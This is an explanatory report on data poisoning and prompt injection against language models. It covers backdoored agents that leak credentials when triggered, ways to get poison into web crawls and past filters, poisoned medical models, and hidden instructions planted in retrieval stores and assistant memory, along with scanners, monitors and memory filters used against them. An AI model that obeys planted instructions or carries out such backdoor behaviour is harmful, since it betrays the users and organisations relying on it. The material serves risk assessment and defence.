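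In that training set, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the punctuation trigger, in a single training run, and the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of prompts. They did not report low doses for the file-path trigger, the one planners would most want to know about. An intruder may need only one execution, and even the 1.4% result implies at least about four in every 10,000 triggered attempts.

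In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also rises with the difficulty of the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026, without mentioning it. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The agent never learned the behaviour from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, despite ending with nearly identical training losses. The attacker can't keep adding poisoned examples either, because in most runs where they outnumbered clean ones, the agent began leaking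 credentials without the trigger, which makes it easy to catch.

So the number of poisoned samples still describes the attack better than their share of the training data, at least in fine-tuning, but 250 is the figure for one easy behaviour. The evidence doesn't support a scenario in which a few hundred web pages make a bank's AI assistant steal.

Studies disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the file-path backdoor's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7%, and they expect models far larger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that larger models kept less of the poisoning's effect after instruction training, with about 40% remaining in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The models, of up to 1.3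 billion parameters, were poisoned to favour one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Before instruction training, the largest model picked the favoured brand 71.5% of the time at a 0.1% dose, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction training reduced that gap to under three points.

The two results may be compatible. Training on clean instructions changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about cars, but rarely changes how it responds to a trigger that never appears in that training data. Both teams used models that are tiny by commercial standards, so neither trend is a safe basis for a forecast.

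### Getting past the crawler and the filters

All these experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could put it there. Their first method was to buy expired domains. They found that for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images it lists. The team bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets and logged requests for the images, without serving any. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

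Their second method was to time malicious edits to Wikipedia. Model developers train on official copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a predictable order. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy even after the live page is corrected. The team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, a figure the 250-document study cites.

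Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain trick, and found none. They proposed that dataset maintainers publish a digital fingerprint of every file, so that users can check a later download against the original. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, but three large datasets released after the paper did not.

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If an attack needs only a few hundred documents, rather than a fixed percentage of the training set, Wikipedia is large enough to hold them and its small share offers no protection.

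The *Computational Propaganda* researchers looked for a way into the other 99.9%, and settled on public comment sections. They broke the chance that a planted comment reaches the training set into three steps and measured each on real crawled pages:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

The values were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages; the paper's range is 100,000 to 1 million. Software that posts comments automatically can do that. Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment box. An attacker who skips such pages has about a 4% chance per comment and needs around 6,300 comments. Spam filters and moderators would raise that number, but the researchers could not measure by how much without spamming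 real websites.

The comment study did not test whether 250 comments can plant a backdoor, so its result should not be joined directly to the 250-document one. It trained its models on data with fixed shares of poison, and its planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the original experiment ran to well over 1,000 tokens, much of it gibberish. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the study's tests, this rewriting removed gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the planted brand claims survived. The original 250-document attack would therefore probably fail at such a developer.

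A filter that stops 99% of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 25,000, which is a serious obstacle for an individual but much less of one for an organised campaign. The same researchers also tried planting poisoned text through online advertisements and found that this hardly ever works, because the text of an advertisement loads after the crawler has saved the page.

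### The people who want models poisoned

Some people are trying to do this openly. In January 2026 Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a project that aims to feed AI companies' crawlers bad data until their models malfunction. Its members reportedly work for large American AI companies. The project runs a web service that generates text and code on request. This material reads normally but contains invented facts or broken logic, and participating website owners set up their sites to serve it to AI crawlers. Other tools, known as tarpits, mainly waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of machine-made pages. Artists can use Nightshade, which alters images so that image generators learn the wrong thing from them. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days.

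Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the best measurement so far in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They read 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed or discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of those concerned data poisoning, not counting Nightshade, which they classed as image protection. A single person, the developer, wrote more than half of the posts on Poison Fountain's own forum and released 11 new versions of the generator in five months.

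The team then collected 2,000 samples of the service's output. Two-thirds of the code samples contained defects, yet 93.6% passed a public filter for training code, almost the same rate as genuine code from GitHub (95.0%), because the filter checks form and cannot tell whether a program is correct. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the survival rate of tarpit pages from 16.4% to 91.9%.

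Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a widely used training set built from Common Crawl. They did not examine any trained model, so the movement's effect on actual products is unknown.

Comparing 564 with 250 is misleadingly alarming because the 250 documents all trained the model to respond to the same trigger in the same way. Poison Fountain's errors vary widely and have no trigger, so they resemble the mistakes already common on the web. Corrupting a model's general knowledge this way should require poisoning a large share of the training text, so the percentage of poisoned text is still a sensible measure for this kind of attack.

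A planner might worry more about the delivery system. Website owners forward their crawler traffic to a central feed, and a new version of the generator takes effect on all their sites at once. Whoever runs the service, or somebody who broke into it, could use every page to train models on the same trigger without the owners doing anything or perhaps even noticing.

### What a buyer can ask, test and scan for

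A company that rents a model over the internet has to rely on what the developer tells it. No available method can prove that a model is free of backdoors, but the company can ask questions with checkable answers. Does the developer keep the exact text it trained on, or fingerprints of it, so that it could search for a trigger later? Does it remove user comments or rewrite web pages before training? What did it do to look for backdoors, and how soon would it tell customers if it found one? The deadline for telling customers belongs in the contract, because a poisoned model exposes all of them at once.

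Ordinary testing gives almost no protection against poisoning, though buyers choose agents largely on benchmark scores. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones after pretraining. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks, including some for safety, and could not tell the poisoned agents from harmless ones given the same fine-tuning.

Evidence conflicts on whether a tester could find the trigger by accident. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes backdoors as fuzzy, meaning that part of the trigger, sometimes a single token, can activate them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted ones could activate backdoors. In the 250-document study, however, similar-looking strings mostly failed to activate the German-switching and harmful-request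 backdoors. How the attacker built the poison may explain the difference. In any case, a tester with no clues about the trigger has a vast number of strings to try.

Buyers who download a model and run it themselves can do more, because they have its parameters. Microsoft built a scanner for them that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner feeds the model the special markers that normally open a chat and collects the output, which often includes pieces of the poisoned data. It then searches this text for strings that act like triggers, for instance by pulling the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt or making its output suddenly predictable. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance.

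*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. If one downloadable model in 100 carries such a backdoor (nobody knows the real figure), a clean scan lowers the chance that a particular model has one from 1% to about 0.12%, or one in 800. Because the test included only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in five. At that rate, a company that scanned 100 models would throw out about 20 good ones to catch the bad one.

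The scanner is also weaker where the backdoor has no fixed trigger or response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central premise on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor. Microsoft warns that its method has trouble with behaviour that varies, such as writing insecure code, and advises against treating it as a "silver bullet".

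Newer methods don't require running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to recover part of the trigger from a fine-tuned model's parameters, which worked on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knows about the method can train the model to defeat it. Other researchers monitor a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor is triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites near-perfect results for this approach on models that researchers had poisoned themselves.

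Poisoning is harder to remove than to detect. AI News noted that the main remedy for a model flagged by Microsoft's scanner is to discard it. Little is lost if the model was a free download, but a company that has spent months adapting it loses that work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) located, with almost perfect accuracy, the parts of language-switching models that recognise the trigger, but found that these parts do not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features did suppress it.

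Running a cleaning method on every model as a precaution can reduce accuracy. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight standard methods to image classifiers with no working backdoor. Seven lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.7 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the model. Cleaning can also fail to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data removed a simple one from all 11 models in one set-up but from only one of eight in another. Language models may behave differently, but a buyer should still treat a cleaned model as suspect.

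For agents, checking what the model does is more dependable. An agent that steals credentials has to issue a command, whatever the trigger was, and software outside the model can inspect that command before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built such a monitor from a small, fast classifier that screens every command and a language model that judges the ones marked critical. It needs no access to the agent's parameters, so it also works for rented models. It caught every theft in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, or about 170 false alarms a day for a company whose agents issue 10,000 commands daily. All the thefts used the same command, so the test is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an attacker who used different ones. Hu and colleagues recommend similar checks, together with tight limits on what an agent may do and human approval for risky steps.

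This kind of monitoring protects against harmful actions by stopping the model's commands. It doesn't prevent a poisoned model from giving a customer wrong advice or recommending the attacker's product, because the model can do either without issuing a command.

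## Poisoning a medical language model with false articles

Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University (2025) tested how easily false articles could corrupt a language model's medical advice. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine, they trained language models on text that included invented medical research. The models learned some false medical claims and could repeat them to anyone who asked, because the attack used no trigger.

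### From fake article to harmful answer

The team sorted the 22 sources in The Pile, a public training set, by whether an outsider could have inserted false text into them. They classed PubMed, the US government's library of medical papers, as stable and the web pages in Common Crawl as vulnerable. In their review *Data poisoning 2018–2025*, Hartle, Mancini and Kerry (2025) put the vulnerable share at 27.4%, more than half of it from Common Crawl.

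The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate 150,000 false articles within a day and had little trouble with its safeguards. The articles covered ten topics in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications), with 5,000 articles per topic, each about 600 tokens long. NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

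The researchers mixed the false articles into the training text of models with 1.3 billion parameters and published none of them on the web. For each field, they trained one model with 0.5% of the tokens replaced and another with 1%. They then targeted vaccines alone, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training tokens and using models of up to 4 billion parameters.

The researchers tested each model by giving it a short opening, such as a vaccine's name followed by "safety", and letting it continue. Fifteen clinicians reviewed the passages. According to Hartle and colleagues, the clinicians could not tell the poisoned model's output from the clean model's, which is unsurprising if most passages from either were harmless. However, poisoned models produced harmful passages significantly more often than the clean model at poisoning rates of both 0.5% and 1%. The p-values, which give the probability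 of a gap at least this large if the poison had no effect, were 0.03 and 0.005 respectively. TechSpot adds that the harm spread to medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

In the best-known result, only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers as saying that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The 4.8% is almost certainly a rise in percentage points. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers at this level of poisoning contained incorrect information, so harmful answers would have roughly tripled, from a little over 2%. A relative increase of 4.8% would be only about a third of a point, too small to detect by reading a few hundred passages.

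The evidence for that rise is fairly weak. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for colleagues, gives a p-value of 0.038 and notes that the team used only one training dataset. A one-sided test would give about the same p-value if 9 of 125 passages were harmful in one group and 3 of 125 in the other. The real counts were probably not much larger.

The one million tokens came from 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The team estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This estimate assumes that the attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training text, although in the 250-document experiment the number of documents needed for a backdoor was nearly constant. It also covers only the cost of generating the articles. An attacker would still have to put them online and get them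 past a developer's filters, and the team skipped both steps.

### What a passed exam proves

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean one on standard benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks were medical, including MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from doctors' licensing exams. This is the study's most important finding for buyers, because vendors often offer an exam score as their main evidence.

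As with the poisoned lending model, the poisoning affects too few test cases to change the overall score much. If 13 of the MedQA questions concern vaccines and the model gets all of them wrong, its score falls by one percentage point, but the margin of error on a test of that length is nearly three points either way. Small models' scores also have little room to fall, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters probably does little better than guessing on a medical exam.

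Larger models that score far above guessing on medical benchmarks can also give harmful advice after poisoning. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that discouraged vaccination. Given notes on real patients, the poisoned model recommended a vaccine in 20.4% of cases, compared with 99.5% for a version fine-tuned on sound answers. On the MedQA benchmark, the poisoned model scored 78.9% and the other version scored 81.9%.

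The researchers call such differences negligible, which slightly understates them. On another exam, the anti-vaccine version scored 3.7 points lower than its clean counterpart, and the standard error of each score was about 0.7. But a version poisoned to recommend unnecessary scans scored higher than its clean counterpart on all three exams. In any case, a buyer would have no clean version for comparison and would see only a respectable score.

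A drop in the score isn't a reliable warning either. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained a 9-billion-parameter model on data that included false statements about the spleen. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam with about 14,000 questions, fell by 8 points. The score of a copy trained on true statements fell by almost as much, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training itself.

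A passing score therefore shows that a model can answer the exam's questions, which is enough to screen out weak models. To test for poisoning, a clinician needs to judge the model's answers to many questions on each topic where a wrong answer could hurt someone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2.4% to 7.2% on one topic, a tester would need about 250 answers from the suspect model and 250 from a clean one. Testing thirty topics would mean reading about 15,000 answers.

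Even asking a model directly about a poisoned fact can fail to reveal the damage. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then had a fixed program pick a capital from eight cards using only the model's yes-or-no answers. At a moderate dose, the smallest model's answers switched the program's pick from the true capital to the false one 63 times. In 26 of these cases, the model still preferred the true capital when asked directly. The opposite was also common. At the highest dose, eight models gave the false capital on at least 95.8% of direct questions, but false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. If the same holds for medical facts, a model could give the right drug dose when asked and still go wrong in a task that depends on it.

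### Checking answers against a medical graph

Alber and colleagues first tried three ordinary fixes on poisoned models. They prompted one model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it retrieved PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of the fixes significantly reduced the harm. This is weak evidence against them, because the models had not been trained to follow instructions and the retrieval test used only nine different abstracts.

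They had more success with a check on the output. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two concepts and the relation between them. Theirs came from BIOS, which software had compiled from PubMed, and held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts. The check works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads an answer and breaks it into three-part claims, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache".
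2. A small model trained on PubMed searches matches each part to the nearest entry in the graph, so that "lung cancer" finds "lung carcinoma". Exact matches take priority.
3. The program looks up the whole claim. If the graph doesn't contain it, the program flags it as possible misinformation.
4. If the claim contained a negation, the program reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no entry for aspirin treating that kind of stroke.

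NYU Langone reports that the check had 91.9% sensitivity, meaning that it caught that share of the harmful passages. Its precision was 80.3%, so about one flag in five was false, and it judged 78.1% of all passages correctly. Together, these figures reveal a serious weakness. Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful, R the sensitivity and P the precision. The check can miss a harmful passage or flag a harmless one, so

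1 − accuracy = h × [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P)/P]

Solving for h gives about 71%. The check must then have flagged around 56% of the harmless passages. This rate isn't apparent from the precision figure because so many of the passages were harmful.

A hospital's model would mostly give harmless answers. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch 64 and miss 6, but it would also flag about 525 of the 930 harmless ones. Only one in nine flagged answers would be harmful. That might be tolerable for a few high-risk topics, where a clinician reads most answers anyway, but a general service would have too many flagged answers for its reviewers to handle.

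Better claim extraction would help, since extracting the claims by hand raised accuracy to 85.5%. A new treatment looks like misinformation until somebody adds it to the graph, and a three-part claim has no obvious place for a dose or a patient's age. The choice of graph also matters. When the researchers tried UMLS, a large medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health, they found no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

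### How 0.001% became a 30% loss of accuracy

Risk planners are more likely to read about this experiment in a broker's briefing than in Nature Medicine. John Farley of the insurance broker Gallagher writes that poisoning 0.001% of training data can reduce a model's accuracy by up to 30%. He cites the review by Hartle and colleagues, whose abstract makes the same claim, but the body of the review takes the two numbers from separate experiments.

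The 0.001% comes from Alber and colleagues, who found that at that level of poisoning a model produced more harmful passages with no meaningful loss of accuracy on medical exams. The 30% appears to come from *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, by He, Xu and colleagues (2024). They altered the worked examples that a user puts in a prompt to show a model how to do a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and left the training data unchanged. Examples corrupted using one open model cut the accuracy of other open models by over 30%.

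He and colleagues also tried altering fewer examples. Accuracy fell by just over 7% when they altered 10% of them, and by 15% when they altered 20%. Farley's claim doesn't hold, because even a share 20,000 times larger than 0.001% did only half the damage he describes, and in a different kind of attack.

Farley also repeats a garbled cost figure, again following the review. He writes that attackers can inject 15 million tokens of misinformation for under $1,000, but at $5 per million tokens, the articles would cost $75. The 15 million was probably 15 trillion originally, the size of a very large training set. Poisoning 0.001% of that would take 150 million tokens, or $750 worth of articles.

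The percentage also appears without context. *What Is Data Poisoning?*, a customer guide from the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes a claim that attacks "induce failures" when about 0.001% of the data is poisoned, but it doesn't identify the model, task or source.

This mistake leads planners to overestimate the daily damage and underestimate how long it would last. A 30% fall in accuracy would probably be noticed within days, so a company expecting one would prepare for a short, dramatic outage. The original experiment suggests a different scenario, in which the model gives harmful answers slightly more often on one topic while its usual scores stay normal. That could continue for a year.

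### What a hospital could plan for

This evidence supports a scenario in which a software firm trains a model on web text to draft replies to patients, and the model absorbs thousands of false articles that someone has published about a vaccine. Suppose the model drafts 10,000 replies about that vaccine in a year. If the rate of harmful drafts rises by 4.8 percentage points, it writes 480 more of them, and if the nurses who review them correct 90%, 48 reach patients. Only the 4.8-point figure comes from an experiment, which used a small model without instruction training. A range of zero to five points would better reflect the uncertainty, especially since instruction training removed most of the planted preferences in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, where one of the tests promoted Pfizer over Moderna.

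A corrupted fine-tuning set makes a better-supported scenario, because Yang and colleagues tested it on much stronger models. Llama 3.3 70B recommended dangerous drug combinations in 94.5% of cases after poisoned fine-tuning, compared with 5.5% after clean fine-tuning. The newer models they tested were no more resistant than older ones. However, the attack needed a substantial share of bad examples, and for some tasks its effect kept growing until about 75% of the data was poisoned. Likewise, in *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued a model's pretraining on plausible falsehoods, and over half of its answers flipped when 50% to 100% of the material was false. The attacker in this scenario should therefore be an employee or data supplier who controls much of the dataset, and the exercise should test who can change it without a second person's approval.

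Yang and colleagues also got similar results without any training. A malicious instruction in the prompt cut GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations from 88.1% to 6.5%. A hospital that protects its training data but lets a contractor edit the assistant's standing instructions is still vulnerable to this easier attack.

Planners should check the source of a "clinical" attack success rate before using it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) lists rates of 60% to 80% for language models in clinical documentation and diagnosis, but the underlying tests used standard language datasets in a laboratory. These rates show that an attack can work but don't measure how often attacks happen each year, which planners need to know to estimate losses.

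The researcher Osmanovic Thunström came closer to a real attack when she invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted reports about it online, including two on a preprint server, where scientists post papers before review. In April 2024, Microsoft Bing's Copilot was telling users about the condition, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Osmanovic Thunström had not expected AI systems to give preprints so much weight. It is unclear whether Copilot was trained on the reports or found them through a live search. A hospital with a similar problem would need to find out, because the two cases require different fixes.

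## Hidden instructions in assistant memory and company knowledge bases

Many companies never train a language model, but their AI assistants read emails, web pages and supplier brochures and store some of what they read. Anyone who plants text in that material can influence the assistant without changing its training data. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had tried to promote themselves this way by making AI assistants remember them as trusted sources.

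### The "Summarize with AI" button

Most major assistants accept links that include a prompt in the web address, and clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in. A website can use this honestly to offer readers a summary of an article. In the cases Microsoft found, the prompt behind the "Summarize with AI" button also asked the assistant to, for example, remember a financial blog as "the go-to source" on cryptocurrency in future conversations. An assistant that follows the request saves it as if it were the user's own preference, although the user never read it.

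Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers collected 50 different prompts of this kind. The 31 companies behind them were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

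The researchers found the prompts while reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They advise customers to search for links to assistants with prompts containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". If they searched the same way, they would have missed prompts with other wording and buttons on pages that nobody had linked to in an email. The count of 31 companies is therefore best treated as a minimum.

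Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how often a click left an entry in an assistant's memory, or whether anybody made a worse decision as a result. It said only that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several tricks previously reported in Copilot no longer worked. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after one careless click is fictional.

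These limits are easy to overlook. A machine-written entry in an OECD incident database, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, implicates "over 50 companies", but that figure appears to be the number of prompts. The entry also classifies the harm as realised because Microsoft tracked actual attempts. A planner who took loss frequencies from such a database would count attempts as losses.

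### Who should own the risk

The click delivers a prompt injection, which poisons the assistant's memory by leaving an entry there. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists prompt injection and memory poisoning separately, and Microsoft applies both labels to this attack. Because the click does not train any model, "prompt injection that persists" describes the attack more accurately than "data poisoning".

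Who deals with the problem tends to depend on its label. If a company calls it data poisoning, it goes to the people who train or select models. They don't see the links in employees' email and may not control the assistant's memory settings. A company that rents its assistant may not have such people at all. If the company calls it prompt injection, it goes to the security team, which will probably look for a filter to catch malicious instructions. A filter might stop the link, but it doesn't affect entries already in memory and can easily miss a false statement that contains no instruction.

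A company can make the security team responsible for links and the assistant's administrator responsible for memory settings, while the department that acts on the answers owns the risk. If an assistant recommends the wrong supplier, for example, the procurement department overpays, and its staff are the most likely to notice a false claim about a supplier. Because the companies in Microsoft's cases are identifiable businesses, procurement staff, unlike security staff, can also ban hidden instructions in tender rules and exclude bidders who use them.

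### How a planted document reaches an answer

In a company knowledge base, a plain false statement can be enough. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what such a statement has to achieve. A retrieval system converts every stored text, and every question, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a question Q, it gives each stored text T a score:

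score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g are the programs that produce the embeddings, and Sim measures how alike two embeddings are. The system passes the k texts with the highest scores to the language model, which uses them to write its answer.

A planted text therefore has to meet two conditions. It must score high enough to be among those k texts (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. The researchers joined a copy of the question to a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that states the false answer as fact. In their example, the passage says that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI.

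In comparisons on one dataset, the attack worked best when the planted text combined the question with the false passage, producing the false answer for 97% of questions. With only the question planted, the system always retrieved it but gave the false answer just 3% of the time. The false passage alone worked for 69% of questions, because the system retrieved only about half of the planted copies.

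The full experiment covered 100 questions from each of three public datasets, with five planted texts per question in stores of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three datasets. Against an agent that searched in several steps, the rates were 72%, 58% and 52%. Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest store, so the percentage of poisoned texts is a poor measure of the danger, as it is for backdoors in pretraining. The planted texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss them.

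Zou and colleagues tried four defences:

- Rewording the question before the search, so that the planted copy no longer matched it exactly, reduced the success rates only to between 79% and 93%.
- A filter for unnatural text could not separate planted passages from genuine ones, because GPT-4 writes fluently.
- Removing duplicates made no difference, since every passage had different wording.
- Retrieving 50 texts instead of five diluted the poison, but the attack still worked on 41% of questions in one dataset.

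The set-up for the main results favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five texts and the researchers had planted five, so the model often saw only planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber retrieved texts that contain the right answer. The 41% result is compatible with this, because many of the other 45 texts may not have contained the answer. A company is therefore more vulnerable on subjects about which it holds few documents. For example, if its only document about a new supplier is the supplier's own brochure, everything the assistant can retrieve about the supplier was written by the supplier.

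Later defences perform better against some attacks. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) reports tests in which two methods that work at the retrieval stage cut one attack's success rate from as much as 90% to 6% or less. That attack relied on wording optimised to match the retrieval system, but a well-written lie on the right subject may work without it. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and seven types of defence, in which combined defences worked better than single ones but still left some risk.

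Assistants that search the web have a similar weakness. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three research agents by adding about 13 words of promotional text to search results. Between 20% and 51% of the finished reports mentioned what the text promoted, depending on the agent and the pages targeted. After the researchers published a draft, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements said people were already trying this.

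### What assistants save and later act on

An attack through memory has three steps, according to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026). The assistant must save the attacker's claim, though not necessarily word for word, then retrieve it in a later conversation and act differently because of it.

Attackers can easily get an assistant to save a false claim to its memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to office assistants that combined five memory designs with four language models. One email said that a colleague had a new address, so that a later message meant for the colleague would go to the attacker. Across 16 scenarios, the assistants saved the planted claim about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. Their memories held only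 five simulated working days before the attack.

The researchers wrote each attack both as a command and as a polite statement. A detector built on a ChatGPT model caught 85% of the commands but only 6% of the polite versions. A model trained specifically to detect prompt injection caught no attacks of either kind. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning. It adds that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

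In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents through longer stretches of work, using the newer GPT-5.6-Luna. They added one malicious text to something the agent read in its first task, such as an email, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task.

| Memory system | Plain malicious text | Text tuned to the memory system | With about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory |
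|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

The runs with earlier conversations also mixed several kinds of work, which by itself weakens the attack. But the extra memories made every system less likely to retrieve the poison and act on it, even compared with other mixed runs.

The differences between systems are easier to understand from a simple product:

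share of later tasks affected = share in which the agent retrieves the poison × share of those in which it obeys

With the plain text, A-MEM's agent retrieved the poison in 90% of later tasks and followed it in 23% of those, so the attack affected 21% of later tasks. Graphiti's agent followed the poison at the same 23% rate but retrieved it in only 33% of tasks, so the attack affected about 8%. Graphiti had saved at least part of the text in 98% of runs, so the protection came from not retrieving it later. A low rate per task still adds up over time. With a full memory, Memora's agent followed the poison in only 5% of later tasks, but this affected 45% of runs.

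Deleting the original entry may not repair the damage. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory can save a record of what it did, and that record may also contain the attacker's claim. With the tuned text, 63% of the tasks in which A-MEM retrieved poison involved at least one such copy.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The study tested a hospital records assistant whose memory all staff share, so any user can poison it by asking carefully worded questions. When the memory was empty, the attack made the assistant look up the wrong patient in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with a Llama model. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 7% and 0%. The test used only one pair of patients and one question, and the assistant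 searched its memory by similar spelling instead of similar meaning, so the drop may differ in size elsewhere. Still, the result agrees with that of *MemoryDojo*. An assistant is probably most exposed when it is new or has few notes on the subject at hand.

### Deciding what may enter memory

Torres and colleagues also built a defence that uses a language model to judge each item before the assistant saves it. The middle of its three settings calculates a vulnerability score:

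V = t × (1 − o)

The value of t depends on the type of item, from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction. The value of o depends on its origin, from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. The defence rejects the item if V is 0.6 or more, or if the item seems useless.

This formula has two gaps that matter to a business. An instruction in a client's email has an o of 0.5 and therefore a V of 0.5, so it passes. Anything the judge classes as a fact has a V of zero, whatever its source, so it passes too. These gaps probably help explain why this setting still admitted at least 70% of the polite attacks with the ChatGPT and Gemini models.

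The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any item that seems likely to change the assistant's behaviour. A second model then checks whether the first has been manipulated. On three of the four language models, this let through an average of 15% of attacks. A further check when the assistant retrieves a memory brought the overall attack success rate below 12% on those models and to 20% on the fourth, a small Llama model, with little loss of usefulness. The attackers in this test did not know about the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

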